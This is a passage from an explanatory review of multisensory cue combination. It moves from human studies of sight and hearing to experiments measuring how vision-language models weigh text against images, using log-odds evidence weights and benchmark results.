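These two results are compatible because, as in the gauge example, small errors in the weights reduce precision only slightly. Here, a visual weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would raise the standard deviation by only 2%. Simulations by Meijer and colleagues confirmed that the standard procedure detects errors in the weights far more reliably than the loss of precision. Their design had a 95% chance of detecting a weight that was off by about 0.06, according to their power analysis.

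The researchers favor causal uncertainty as the explanation for the extra weight on vision. They encouraged people to believe in a common source by telling them that each stimulus came from somebody hitting the back of the screen with a stick. But people may have sometimes doubted this and relied on what they saw. Suppose someone thinks a common source is 80% likely and would report the light's position if the sources were separate. With equally reliable cues, the visual weight is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

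Some of the participants' reports support this explanation. Thirteen said they had occasionally noticed the light and the sound in different places, and seven volunteered that they reported the light's position when the two seemed to have different sources. However, the other 23 also gave vision too much weight (p = 0.0006). The causal inference model doesn't require people to be aware of their doubts, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it does make the doubts hard to verify.

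Meijer and colleagues consider two other explanations. One is Battaglia's prior, and the other is that a sound makes people see more precisely, for instance by making them more alert. In that second case, people could be weighting the cues correctly, and the error would be in predicting their weights from trials without sound. All three explanations predict small departures in precision, which the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect.

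Even a small conflict between the cues can raise doubts that they share a source, so Meijer and colleagues suggest strengthening the impression that they do, for example by using more trials in which the cues match, or natural faces and voices.

### Little gain from a second cue

*Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* (Arnold, Petrie and colleagues, 2019) reports a more basic failure. Twenty people judged whether the second of two stimuli was to the left or right of the first, using striped patches, bursts of noise or both. The researchers set the difficulty so that people answered correctly about two-thirds of the time with either sense alone. In a second experiment, nine people judged which of two lights or sounds pulsed faster.

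| Experiment | Average of the two senses alone | Each person's better sense | Both senses together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location (20 people) | 65% | 67% | 69% |
| Pulse rate (9 people) | 71% | 73% | 75% |

People performed significantly better with both cues than they did on average with a single sense, but not significantly better than with their better sense alone (p = 0.155 for location and 0.419 for rate). Arnold and colleagues conclude that people do not generally weight cues by their precision.

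They compare that rule with a simpler one called probability summation, in which people follow whichever signal happens to be stronger on each trial. This needs no estimate of reliability. Both rules predict a person's sensitivity with two cues from the sensitivities A and V for sound and vision alone:

combined sensitivity = (Aᵏ + Vᵏ)^(1/k),

where k is 2 for precision weighting and 3 for probability summation. Sensitivity here is the distance between the internal signals for "left" and "right", measured in units of their noise.

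The two rules make very similar predictions. If each sense alone gives 65% correct answers, as in the location experiment, precision weighting should give about 71% with both senses and probability summation about 69%. The observed 69% favours probability summation, the simpler rule, but the difference is too small to settle much. For location, the statistical evidence favoured a match with precision weighting by about 2.4 to 1, and a match with probability summation only somewhat more strongly. For rate, the evidence was about 3 to 1 against a match with precision weighting. Neither rule predicted individual results well, and Arnold and colleagues suspect that different people use different rules.

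Comparing performance using both senses with the better single sense also makes a gain harder to find. This is the correct baseline, as Scheller and Nardini showed, but the better of two noisy scores tends to be too high. In the location experiment, each score came from 240 trials. Even if a person's true score were 65% with each sense, chance would raise the better measured score to nearly 67% on average. That is about what the researchers observed, so the baseline may explain some of the missing gain.

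The evidence for wrong weights is stronger. When the patch and the noise pointed in opposite directions, 18 of the 20 people followed vision more often than hearing, although the two senses were about equally accurate. The lean towards vision was also not clearly related to which sense a person was better with. In the rate experiment, people showed no significant lean either way.

### Children and feedback

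Children seem to gain even less from a second cue. Negen, Chere and colleagues (2019), in *Sensory Cue Combination in Children Under 10 Years of Age*, counted 26 earlier tests of whether a second cue made children under ten more precise. Only one had found a gain, about what chance would produce. The tests covered many pairs of cues, including sight and touch, sight and hearing, and two visual cues to depth. In one unusually large study of 142 children aged 6 to 12, the gain appeared only after about age ten and a half.

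One theory is that young children benefit from keeping their senses separate. Their eyes, ears and skulls are growing quickly, so they need to check one sense against another, and fusing the two would hide the errors. Another possibility is that the brain can't do the computation until around puberty. Under either theory, children younger than about ten should fail every task.

The 2019 experiments contradict this. Children aged 7 to 10 wore a virtual reality headset and looked for a tiny woman in a hot-air balloon behind a wall. They heard a burst of noise from her position, saw dots drift a seventh of the way towards it, or both. The children saw where she had been after each trial with one cue but not after trials with both, so feedback could not directly teach them to combine the cues.

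When the 25 children under ten had both cues, the variance of their answers averaged 78% of the variance with each child's better cue alone (p = 0.005). A repeat with 30 other children gave 73% (p < 0.001). In both experiments, the children's precision did not differ significantly from that of ideal combination.

In a third experiment, researchers varied the feedback and tested which strategy best predicted each child's answers. Of 67 children, 65% best fitted a model that combined the cues, about half of them with ideal weights and nearly all the rest with biased ones. Most of the others switched between cues or used only vision. The share who combined cues was 88% among children who got feedback only on single-cue trials, 64% among those who got it on every trial, and 41% among those who got it only on trials with both cues. The individual classifications are less certain than the overall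 pattern, because the best model beat the runner-up by at least ten to one for only 34 children.

Children can combine cues before age ten under the right conditions. Feedback on each cue separately could help by showing them how reliable the cue is or by correcting a constant error in it, but the experiments do not show which.

### When confidence and accuracy come apart

To weight cues by reliability, people need some indication of how reliable each one is. Confidence is usually a good enough indication, because people tend to be more confident when they are more accurate. In *Automatic multisensory integration follows subjective confidence rather than objective performance*, Gao, Xue and colleagues used a stimulus for which this relation does not hold.

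The stimulus was a cloud of moving dots. In the "high-energy" version, half the dots moved in the main direction, left or right, but a large share moved the opposite way (31% or 45% for most participants). In the "low-energy" version, only a quarter moved in the main direction, but few or none moved the opposite way. When 99 people judged the dots alone, they were less accurate but more confident with the high-energy version.

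The researchers then added a noise that faded out in one ear as it faded in at the other, which sounds like movement. They asked people to judge the direction of the sound and ignore the dots. The dots agreed with the sound on half the trials, so they carried no information about its direction and their ideal weight was zero. People gave the dots an average weight of 0.29 in the high-energy version and 0.20 in the low-energy version (p = 0.0009). Accuracy on the sounds also fell further with the high-energy dots.

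Gao and colleagues explain this with a model in which people never consult their confidence. Each stimulus produces an internal signal, negative for left and positive for right. High-energy dots make these signals vary much more but move the left and right averages only slightly further apart, so people make more mistakes. The wider variation also produces more extreme signals, so people feel more confident if they judge confidence by the size of the signal.

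The same extreme signals have a larger effect on judgements of the sound. The model takes a weighted sum of the two signals, using the same visual weight for both kinds of dots. Suppose the visual weight is 0.25, the sound weight is 0.75, and the sound gives a signal of +1, for rightward. If the dots give −2, the total is 0.25 × (−2) + 0.75 × 1 = +0.25, and the person answers "right". If they give −4, the total is −0.25 and the answer becomes "left". The calculation does not correct for the fact that high-energy dots produce large signals by mistake more often.

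This model fitted much better than one that based the weights on people's accuracy with each sense. A third model, in which people ignore the dots when the two signals differ too much, was almost impossible to distinguish from the first.

There are two reasons not to take the paper's title too literally. In the first group of 24 people, the high-energy dots raised accuracy as well as confidence, so only the other 75 people saw stimuli that separated confidence from accuracy, though the researchers report the same overall pattern in each group. More importantly, a simpler measure of influence gives the opposite result. Sensitivity was higher when the dots and the sound agreed than when they disagreed, by 0.80 for low-energy dots but only 0.61 for high-energy ones. The two measures can differ because the estimated weight accounts for how well people see each stimulus, so a cue that people see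 poorly can have a high weight and still shift fewer answers in its direction.

We also don't yet know whether the result applies when both cues are relevant. Gao and colleagues predict that it does, and that people will give too much weight to unreliable cues that inspire confidence. For the gauge, this would mean that a model's stated confidence in a reading is a poor substitute for measuring how much its readings vary.

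### Cues that are wrong on average

Combining cues can do harm when one of them is biased. Suppose two independent cues both have variance σ², and one is right on average while the other is off by b. Their plain average has variance σ²/2 and bias b/2, so its mean squared error is σ²/2 + b²/4. The unbiased cue alone has a mean squared error of σ². Averaging is therefore worse once b exceeds √2 × σ, or about 1.4 times the standard deviation of one cue.

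This assumes that the observer knows which cue to trust. Someone who has to pick a cue at random has an expected squared error of σ² + b²/2, which is exactly twice that of averaging, however large the bias.

People also have such biases naturally. If someone hears things 2° too far right and sees them 1° too far left, a light and a sound in the same place will seem 3° apart on average. If people use causal inference, that person should be less inclined to combine them. *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults* (Negen, Slater and colleagues, 2022) tested this prediction in two experiments.

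In the first, 95 children aged 7 to 10 judged which of two surfaces slanted more, using texture, the difference between the two eyes' views, or both. On some trials one surface had only the texture cue and the other had only the binocular cue, which revealed any bias between the cues. The children as a group did not gain from having both cues, but those with below-median bias did (p = 0.026), unlike those with above-median bias (p = 0.129). Bias and age together explained only 8% of the variation in the gain. The median bias was surprisingly large, at 18.6°, and random measurement error probably inflated the highest biases.

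A correlation can't show that bias prevents combination, so the second experiment included training meant to reduce the bias. Thirty-nine adults located a hidden cartoon dog using a sound, drifting dots, or both. They then completed 26 training trials with feedback on single cues, and a second test that continued this feedback. The average bias fell from 2.68° to 2.05°, and having both cues improved precision more than it had before training (p = 0.001).

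The study had no untrained control group, so practice might explain the improvement. The researchers also preregistered a test of whether a person's bias predicted the gain after controlling for the change between sessions and stable individual differences. The relationship was not significant (p = 0.411). They think the experiment may have had too little power to separate such closely related variables.

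An unplanned analysis of the adults' answers before training gave clearer results. It estimated that people combined the cues on more than 85% of trials when there was no bias, but on fewer than 10% when the bias was twice the standard deviation of the ideal combined estimate. For equally noisy cues, that bias is √2 × σ, the point beyond which averaging is worse than using the unbiased cue alone. People's behaviour fits this threshold closely, but someone who doesn't know which cue is biased would still do better to average.

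Negen and colleagues suggest that differences in bias could explain why some studies of sight and hearing find a gain and others do not. To check this, researchers would need to measure the bias between cues as well as the noise in each, which most standard designs do not do.

### Attention and the question asked

In the simplest theory, weights depend only on how reliable the cues are, whatever a person is trying to report. Rohe and Noppeney (2018), in *Reliability-Weighted Integration of Audiovisual Signals Can Be Modulated by Top-down Attention*, tested this with people in a brain scanner. A cloud of dots and a burst of noise appeared together, in the same place or about 6° apart. People reported where the dots were in some sessions and where the noise was in others. To vary the reliability of vision, the researchers clustered the dots tightly or spread them out.

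People gave vision more weight when they reported the dots than when they reported the noise (p = 0.016). The difference was largest with the spread-out dots, when sight and hearing were about equally reliable. Answers then moved towards whichever cue people had to report, whereas with the tight cluster they moved towards the dots in both cases. Activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a region towards the back of the brain, followed a similar pattern, depending on both reliability and which sense people reported.

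The analysis included only five people, although each spent about 18 hours in the scanner. The experiment also changed attention and the required answer together, so it can't show which mattered. A causal inference observer would answer the two questions differently even without any change in attention, because the fallback estimate is the position of the dots in one case and of the noise in the other. The result resembles Hershberger and Misceo's finding that the dominant sense depended on how people gave their answer.

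### What a failed prediction refutes

Researchers disagree about how strongly such failures count against the theory. Negen and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Rahnev and Denison, *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, for the many studies that found no gain from a second cue. Rahnev also worked on the moving-dot experiment.

Arnold and colleagues call human cue combination suboptimal in their title, but they qualify the word. They note that a combination rule is optimal only under a given model, and that people can do better or worse than predicted if the model's assumptions are wrong. Like the defenders of Bayesian models mentioned earlier, they hold that a failed prediction is evidence against one model, not the whole framework.

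This defense is logically fair, but it protects the framework only because the framework predicts very little by itself. The inverse-variance rule makes definite predictions only because of its added assumptions, and each experiment tests the rule and those assumptions together. When a prediction fails, a defender can replace one assumption and keep the rest. The question is then whether the new assumption can fail a test of its own.

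One possible replacement is that people estimate the weights with random error. Alais and Burr suggested this to explain why people might fall short of the ideal. Arnold and colleagues object that it could make the hypothesis unfalsifiable, since it can explain away almost any missing gain. Random error also can't explain the lean towards vision, because it should favour hearing as often as sight.

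Battaglia's prior explains the lean, and it can be tested on tasks where hearing is normally the better sense. If lifelong experience sets the prior, people should lean towards hearing when they judge timing. In Arnold's rate experiment, the nine participants instead leaned slightly towards vision on average, but this lean was not significant, and nine people are too few to settle whether the prediction holds.

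Causal uncertainty and a prior that vision is precise predict different errors when people report a sound's position. In Meijer's experiment, people judged the position of the whole event, and those who doubted that the sight and sound shared a source could fall back on vision. If they had to report the sound's position instead, they would fall back on hearing and give vision too little weight, whereas people with a prior that vision is precise would still give it too much. Rohe and Noppeney's results with the spread-out dots fit causal uncertainty better, since answers about the noise moved towards the noise. Those results come from five people, and attention could explain them too, so the comparison needs repeating with a sample the size of Meijer's.

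## How vision-language models weigh text against images

People who misweight sight and hearing usually lean towards sight. Early reports on vision-language models described a lean towards text instead. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models a picture, a question about it and a passage of text, and found that many of them followed the text when it contradicted the picture, which they called "blind faith in text". But Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, tested another ten models and found that most preferred the picture.

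### Blind faith in text or a preference for images

Deng and colleagues tested two versions each of GPT-4o and Claude, and six open models with up to 34 billion parameters, all from 2024. The 5,500 questions were about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. Each question came with a text that supported the right answer, supported a wrong one, or was unrelated. The prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors.

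The researchers asked each question with the picture alone, the text alone, and both. They looked only at the questions on which the picture alone and the text alone led to different answers. The text preference ratio is the share of these on which the model, given both inputs, repeated its text-only answer, excluding cases where it gave a third answer. The table shows the ratio for five models when the text supported a wrong answer.

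| Model | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 10% | 3% | 29% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 18% | 49% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29% | 37% | 70% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku | 83% | 48% | 77% | 6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 86% | 88% | 84% | 59% |

"Blind faith" in text describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B fairly well but hardly fits Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o followed the wrong text in 1% of conflicts about web pages and 49% of those about mathematics, which is hard to explain with one fixed preference for text. Details of the prompt also mattered, as Phi3.5 followed the text more often when the text came before the image. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average text preference ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%.

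Yan and colleagues (April 2026) tested ten models that accept text, images and sound. Each of their 1,000 items combined a sentence, such as "the bird is squawking", with a picture and a sound about two other subjects. The models chose which of three labels best described what the item was mainly about. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture's label in 72% of cases and the sentence's in 7%. Eight of the ten models chose the picture's label more than half the time. The other two, Qwen3-Omni-30B and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, chose the sentence's label in 52% of cases, but they also favoured the picture when there was no sound.

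These results don't contradict each other, because the experiments used different texts and questions as well as different models. Deng's texts directly answered a specific question. Yan's were labels turned into short sentences, and a picture is arguably a better guide than a caption to what an example is "mainly about".

Yan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity which input it would follow. On questions about whether an object was in a picture, a classifier gave a false "yes" a higher warning score than a correct "no" in about 94% of random pairs, averaged over three open models. An operator with access to a model's internals could use such a classifier to flag answers that probably follow the wrong input, though it would not show why the model followed that input.

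### What a count of wins leaves out

Suppose the dial in a photograph shows 6.2 bar, the log entry is 6.6, and a model answers 6.6. The model may barely be able to read the dial, so nearly all its evidence comes from the log. Or it may read the dial well when given only the photograph, but discount the photograph whenever there is also a log entry.

These cases differ in whether the cause is evidence strength or integration bias. Evidence strength is how far an input, taken alone, moves the model towards an answer. Integration bias is extra weight that the model gives one modality beyond what its evidence strength accounts for. A sharper camera would help a model that can't read the dial, but do little for one that discounts photographs. Counting answers doesn't distinguish the two models, because the count is the same for both.

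The same problem makes it hard to interpret attempts to fix the models. Deng and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, some with helpful, misleading or irrelevant texts. Its accuracy on photographs with misleading texts rose from 29% to 71%, while its accuracy with helpful texts fell from 92% to 88%. When text and image conflicted, the trained model also followed correct texts much more often than incorrect ones. The researchers took this as a sign that it had become better at telling them apart.

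A model that gave all text less weight could show much the same pattern. Correct text conflicts with the answer the model would give from the picture alone mainly when the model has misread the picture. In those cases the visual evidence is often weak, so even text with a low weight can determine the answer.

### Adding evidence as log-odds

In October 2026, Barua and colleagues separated evidence strength from integration bias by measuring the model's preference given each input alone. They expressed preferences as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. If a model gives 6.6 a probability of 0.88 and 6.2 a probability of 0.12, the ratio is about 7.3 and the log-odds are about 2. Log-odds of zero mean the model has no preference, and negative log-odds mean it prefers 6.2.

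Write T for the answer that the text supports, V for the answer that the image supports, and t and v for the text and image themselves. Bayes' rule gives

P(T | t, v) / P(V | t, v) = [P(t, v | T) / P(t, v | V)] × [P(T) / P(V)].

The last factor is the prior preference between the two answers. If the text and the image are independent once the answer is known, the factor before it splits into one ratio for the text and one for the image. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

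s = e_T + e_V + π.

Here s is the model's log-odds with both inputs, π is the prior log-odds, and e_T and e_V are the evidence from the text and the image. The image normally favours V, so e_V is normally negative.

A tester can calculate the evidence, which isn't directly observable, from simpler measurements. Asking the question alone gives π, and asking it with only the text gives e_T + π, so subtracting π leaves e_T. The same method works for the image. Together, these three measurements predict the result of asking the question with both the text and the image.

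For numerical cues this is the inverse-variance rule in another form. With Gaussian errors, a reading x provides evidence for a candidate a over a candidate b equal to

(a − b)(x − m) / σ²,

where m is the midpoint between the candidates and σ² is the variance of the reading. Take a dial reading of 6.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and a log entry of 6.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The evidence for 6.6 over 6.2 is 0.4 × (−0.2) / 0.04 = −2 from the dial and 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.16 = 0.5 from the log. With no prior preference the total is −1.5, which gives 6.6 a probability of 0.18. The inverse-variance average of 6.28, with its variance of 0.032, gives the same −1.5. Reliability is already part of the evidence, so an ideal observer needs no further weights.

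A real model may need them, so Barua and colleagues added two:

s = β_T·e_T + β_V·e_V + π.

These weights don't have to add up to 1, because they aren't shares of an estimate. Their ratio, β_T/β_V, measures integration bias, and a value above 1 means a bias towards text. If a model in the gauge example had a weight of 1 for the log and 0.2 for the photograph, the total would be 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the model would narrowly favour the log even though it provided only a quarter as much evidence as the photograph.

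### Testing the rule on 2,765 conflicts

The test used 1,000 questions about documents, 1,000 about photographs and 765 about real-world scenes. In one question, the picture shows a clear blue sky and the passage describes an overcast, grey one. Many of the passages came from Deng and colleagues' experiment. The four open models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

To vary the quality of the evidence, the researchers replaced between 0% and 100% of the words in a passage with random ones, at six levels, and blurred the picture at six strengths, giving 36 conditions for each question. Preferences shifted smoothly towards whichever input was clearer. On documents, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the image when both inputs were clean, but even the mildest blur made it favour the text, probably because blur quickly makes small print unreadable.

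Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights for each model and dataset using the 11 conditions in which at most one input was degraded. They then predicted the log-odds for new questions in the other 25 conditions, where both inputs were degraded. The table shows the share of variance explained (R²), averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | Weighted evidence | Evidence without weights | More confident input only |
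|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

The weighted rule also came closest when the researchers compared predicted and observed probabilities directly. This direct comparison guards against the weakness of R² that Scarfe described.

More complicated rules fit the data only slightly better. Letting the weight of one input depend on the strength of the other raised R² by at most 0.001. Giving the prior its own weight and adding a constant raised it by at most 0.017. In a separate comparison that used all 36 conditions for fitting, a random forest, which can learn almost any relation between the three measurements and the outcome, raised R² by at most 0.015. The 14–31% of variance that the rule leaves unexplained therefore probably comes from something that single-input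 measurements don't capture. The rule's restriction on the prior's weight did fail for Qwen3.5-4B, whose prior counted only 53–66% as much as Bayes' rule requires.

The comparison rules out a model that always follows its more confident input, but doesn't test one that follows the text on some runs and the image on others. Such a model would average the two probabilities instead of adding log-odds. The random forest could have learned that pattern, so averaging probabilities can't fit much better than the weighted rule, though it might fit nearly as well. The experiment also can't show whether agreement makes these models more confident, as the rule predicts, because the text and the image supported different answers in every question.

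Barua and colleagues then degraded the inputs in new ways. They blacked out a growing share of the pixels and rewrote the passages to support the answer less and less. A passage that had named a skier's brand as Rossignol became one about well-known French sports equipment, and eventually one with no brand. Without refitting, the old weights explained nearly as much variance as newly fitted ones. The shortfall was at most 0.021, and for three of the four models the old weights did slightly better. The ratio β_T/β_V changed by less than 10% for each of these four models and three larger ones.

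This is the strongest result in the paper, because there would be no reason to expect a rule that merely described the original blur and word noise to work here. But only the weights carried over, so a tester would still need to measure each input alone under the new conditions. The weights also differed between datasets, so a plant operator couldn't use weights from photographs of skiers for gauges.

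### How text wins against a bias towards images

The next table separates evidence strength from integration bias for clean inputs. Each cell lists the figures for documents, photographs and real-world scenes, in that order. The last column is the product of the first two, calculated before rounding, and shows how much the text contributed on average relative to the image.

| Model | Text evidence ÷ image evidence | Integration bias (β_T/β_V) | Text contribution ÷ image contribution |
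|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.36, 1.40, 2.66 | 1.06, 1.45, 1.44 | 1.4, 2.0, 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44, 2.03, 2.88 | 0.66, 0.56, 0.68 | 0.95, 1.1, 1.9 |
| Gemma3-4B | 1.58, 1.41, 3.77 | 0.96, 1.04, 1.27 | 1.5, 1.5, 4.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 1.86, 2.83, 3.07 | 0.65, 0.62, 0.56 | 1.2, 1.8, 1.7 |

Text provided the stronger evidence in every case, because the passage states the answer while the model has to work it out from the picture. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave images more weight on all three datasets, but text still contributed more on average in five of the six model-dataset pairs. A tester who only counted answers could easily have concluded that these two models were biased towards text, when they were biased towards images.

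The bias towards images in these two models is well established, but the apparent bias towards text in the others is less certain. When the researchers refitted the weights to averages over many questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio for real-world scenes fell from 1.44 to 1.09, and Gemma3-4B's fell from 1.27 to 0.95. This may be because random error in a measurement pulls its fitted weight towards zero. If the visual measurements were noisier, the images would seem to have less weight than they really did.

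In two of the three families tested at a second size, the larger model gave images relatively more weight. Qwen2.5-VL-7B weighted the two inputs almost equally, and Gemma3-12B had ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. Qwen3.5-9B was similar to its smaller version. The shift toward images in the other two families may help explain why Deng and colleagues found less text-following in larger LLaVA-NeXT models. For photographs with wrong texts, the text-following ratio fell from 86% at 7 billion parameters to 68% at 34 billion.

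Barua and colleagues suggest that the same rule reconciles Deng's results with Yan's. This is plausible, since Deng and colleagues also found that models tended to follow the more certain input. But it remains a conjecture for the models in those two studies, because nobody fitted the weights for them in this experiment.

The measurements are limited because they compare the probabilities of two answers that the researchers supplied, rather than answers the models wrote freely. As a check, the researchers let the models reason in words before choosing between the two answers. They discarded the 20–25% of cases in which the choice depended on the order of the options. Of the remaining choices, 75–82% matched the sign of the log-odds.

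Formatting can also distort the scores. Gemma3-4B gave very little probability to "no" at the start of an answer because it tended to write "No", so the researchers had to begin its answers with "The answer is" to get usable scores. With the picture alone, the models favored the picture's answer on only 69–91% of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, so some of the weak visual evidence came from pictures that were ambiguous or that the models misread.

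### Copying behind an average weight

In September 2026, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reported experiments on recoloured objects, robots and numerical estimation. In the numerical test, six open vision-language models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line. Each picture showed the marker as a blob at one of six levels of blur and noise. A sentence gave the position at one of six levels of precision, from an exact value to an interval 0.5 wide. In the conflict trials, the positions given by the picture and the sentence differed by 0.05 or 0.10.

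The researchers followed the method Ernst and Banks had used with people. For each of 36 combinations of picture and sentence, they predicted the ideal weights from single-cue errors and compared them with the weights each model used. When a model's weights are plotted against the ideal weights, a slope of 1 means that the model's weight changes as much as the ideal weight does. With a slope of 0.11, a rise of 0.5 in the ideal weight would raise the model's weight by only about 0.06.

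| Model | Slope, Gaussian ideal | Slope, uniform ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The two columns differ in how the ideal observer interprets the sentence. Suppose a log gives the pressure as between 6.0 and 6.4, and a precise dial reads 6.1. If the observer assumes every pressure in that interval is equally likely, its best answer stays close to 6.1. If it assumes a Gaussian distribution, with 6.2 the most likely value, its best answer moves towards 6.2. The uniform assumption fits the wording better, and under it the six models achieved between 11% and 82% of the ideal slope. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looks almost perfect under the Gaussian assumption but clearly deficient under the uniform one, so a tester who reports a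 slope also has to report which assumption was used.

A good slope doesn't guarantee that the weights are right, either. Qwen3-VL-32B had the best slope, but it still gave the picture a weight of 0.70 when the picture was clean and the sentence gave an exact position. The slope also depends on whether the model can read the picture. Without the ruler, five of the models gave the picture an average weight of at most 0.07, while the ideal was between 0.02 and 0.20.

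Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of individual answers were exactly the midpoint of the interval in the sentence. Copying is sensible when the sentence gives an exact value, but only one of the six levels of wording did so. An image weight of 0.3 therefore often meant that a model copied the text on most trials and read the picture on the rest, switching between the two sources rather than blending them (the distinction described earlier).

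This can be compatible with Barua and colleagues' finding that models combine evidence from both inputs, because a model can combine the evidence in its probabilities and still give an answer that matches only one source. Suppose a model correctly adds the evidence for 6.2 and 6.6 and assigns 6.6 a probability of 0.6. If it always gives its most likely answer, it outputs 6.6 every time. If it samples its answers, it outputs 6.6 on 60% of runs and 6.2 on the rest. In both cases, it never outputs 6.4.

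### Three scores for nine models

BayesBench, which Ma and colleagues published in December 2025, tested nine models, including commercial ones such as GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models estimated the position of a marker, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. In the first three tasks, they received text, a picture or both. Each model's overall result is the average of three scores.

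The accuracy score compares a model's error with that of always guessing the middle of the range. The efficiency score compares the model's error when given both inputs with the error of a reliability-weighted average of its answers to each input alone. A value above 1 means the model did better than this average. The consistency score counts how often blurring the picture, providing more examples or adding information to the instructions changes the model's reliance on its prior in the direction Bayes' rule predicts.

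GPT-5 Mini had very low errors but combined its inputs poorly. On the maze task, its error was 1% of the guessing baseline with text alone and 20% with the picture alone. Treating these errors as scatter, the inverse-variance rule gives the picture a weight of

0.01² / (0.01² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.0025.

The model should therefore have practically ignored the picture, but the picture still affected its answers. It relied on the text too little, which is the opposite of blind faith in text. The researchers had asked for answers without reasoning, but they could only reduce this model's reasoning, not switch it off. They attribute its near-perfect text results to the reasoning that remained.

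Llama-4 Maverick did better than the reliability-weighted average, which a model can do by combining its inputs more flexibly. A random forest did predict the model's answers to text and picture together from its answers to each alone better than any weighted average. Another possible explanation is that the text helps the model read the picture. If so, its picture-only answers understate what it gets from the picture when it has both. Meijer and colleagues raised a similar possibility for people.

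One of the efficiency score's two reference averages derives its weights only from how much the model's answers vary, without checking whether those answers are correct. A model that misread every picture in the same way could therefore seem very reliable by this measure.

The consistency score, which rates how well a model adapts to uncertainty, is even less informative about how the model weighs text against images. GPT-5 Mini had the highest total across tasks even though it failed to give less weight to a poor image. It scored 11.9 out of a possible 15, ahead of Llama-4 Maverick with 10.9.

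Part of the reason is that Ma and colleagues measured the effect of blur on trials with only a picture. The score therefore measures whether a model relies more on its prior when the picture gets worse, but not whether it relies more on the text. It also counts only the direction of change. A shift of 0.001 scores the same as a shift of 0.5, and no change gets full credit. The researchers ignored the size of the shift because a model that still reads blurred pictures well needs to adjust less. That is reasonable for comparing models, but judging whether a model discounts a fogged photograph enough also requires the size.

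### Perception errors in late-2026 models

The most recent commercial model in these conflict experiments is Gemini 3.1 Pro, and several generations have followed it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and 316 include a picture. The benchmark shows how well current models extract evidence from pictures, which is one of the quantities in the log-odds rule, but it can't measure integration bias because it doesn't set text against images.

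The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a question as correct only if the model answers four versions of it correctly on four runs each. On this score, the nine best models got 83–97% on text-only questions but 64–89% on questions with pictures.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers across the 18 models. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI model classified the errors, and a second one agreed on the cause in 84% of cases. The 73% figure doesn't apply to models' mistakes in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

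More reasoning did little to fix these errors. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low lowered its score on the stricter measure by 42.4 percentage points for mathematics and algorithms but by only 3.1 for vision. If a model initially misreads a needle, further reasoning may therefore not correct the error.

Reading a gauge requires judging a position or direction. Suppose the needle is at 6.2 bar, the log entry is also 6.2, and the model misreads the dial in the photograph as 6.7. The model would then treat the two sources as conflicting, although they agree. If the log-odds rule holds for these newer models, giving the photograph more weight would make the wrong answer more likely. An operator who wants the model to rely on the photograph therefore has to check how well the model reads the dial from the photograph alone before deciding how much weight to give it.

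## What models do with prior knowledge, redundant cues and mismatched inputs

The experiments in the last section set one input against another. To measure how much a model relies on prior knowledge, a tester has to show the model something that contradicts what it learned in training.

### Objects in the wrong colour

Xie and Alanwar, in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, followed their marker experiment with a test of this kind. They recoloured photographs of things with a typical colour, such as bananas, broccoli and stop signs, so that a banana became purple. A box marked the object. Six open models then answered two questions about each picture, which asked for the colour of "the banana inside the box" and of "the object inside the box". The picture is the same for both questions, so any difference between the answers comes from the word.

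The models reported the false colour on 64–79% of clean images, so they usually followed the image. Naming the object in the question lowered the probability of the false colour by 4 to 9 percentage points, a clear effect in five of the six models. For things with no typical colour, such as cups and cars, naming raised the probability of the colour shown by 0 to 9 points. Perhaps a name helps a model find the object. If so, the drop of 4 to 9 points understates how much the word biases the model towards the object's usual colour. The drop also excludes any effect of prior knowledge triggered by the banana's shape, which is visible whether or not the question names the object.

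The researchers then drained the colour from the photographs in steps. In five of the six models the name mattered more as the colour faded, which is the direction Bayes' rule requires. The name cut the probability of the false colour by 6–12% of its value on clean images and by 10–36% at the fourth level of fading. It is unknown whether these are the right amounts. They tried to calculate the ideal answer from each model's own prior, but dropped the calculation because it was off by up to 32 percentage points even for objects without a typical colour, where the prior shouldn't matter.

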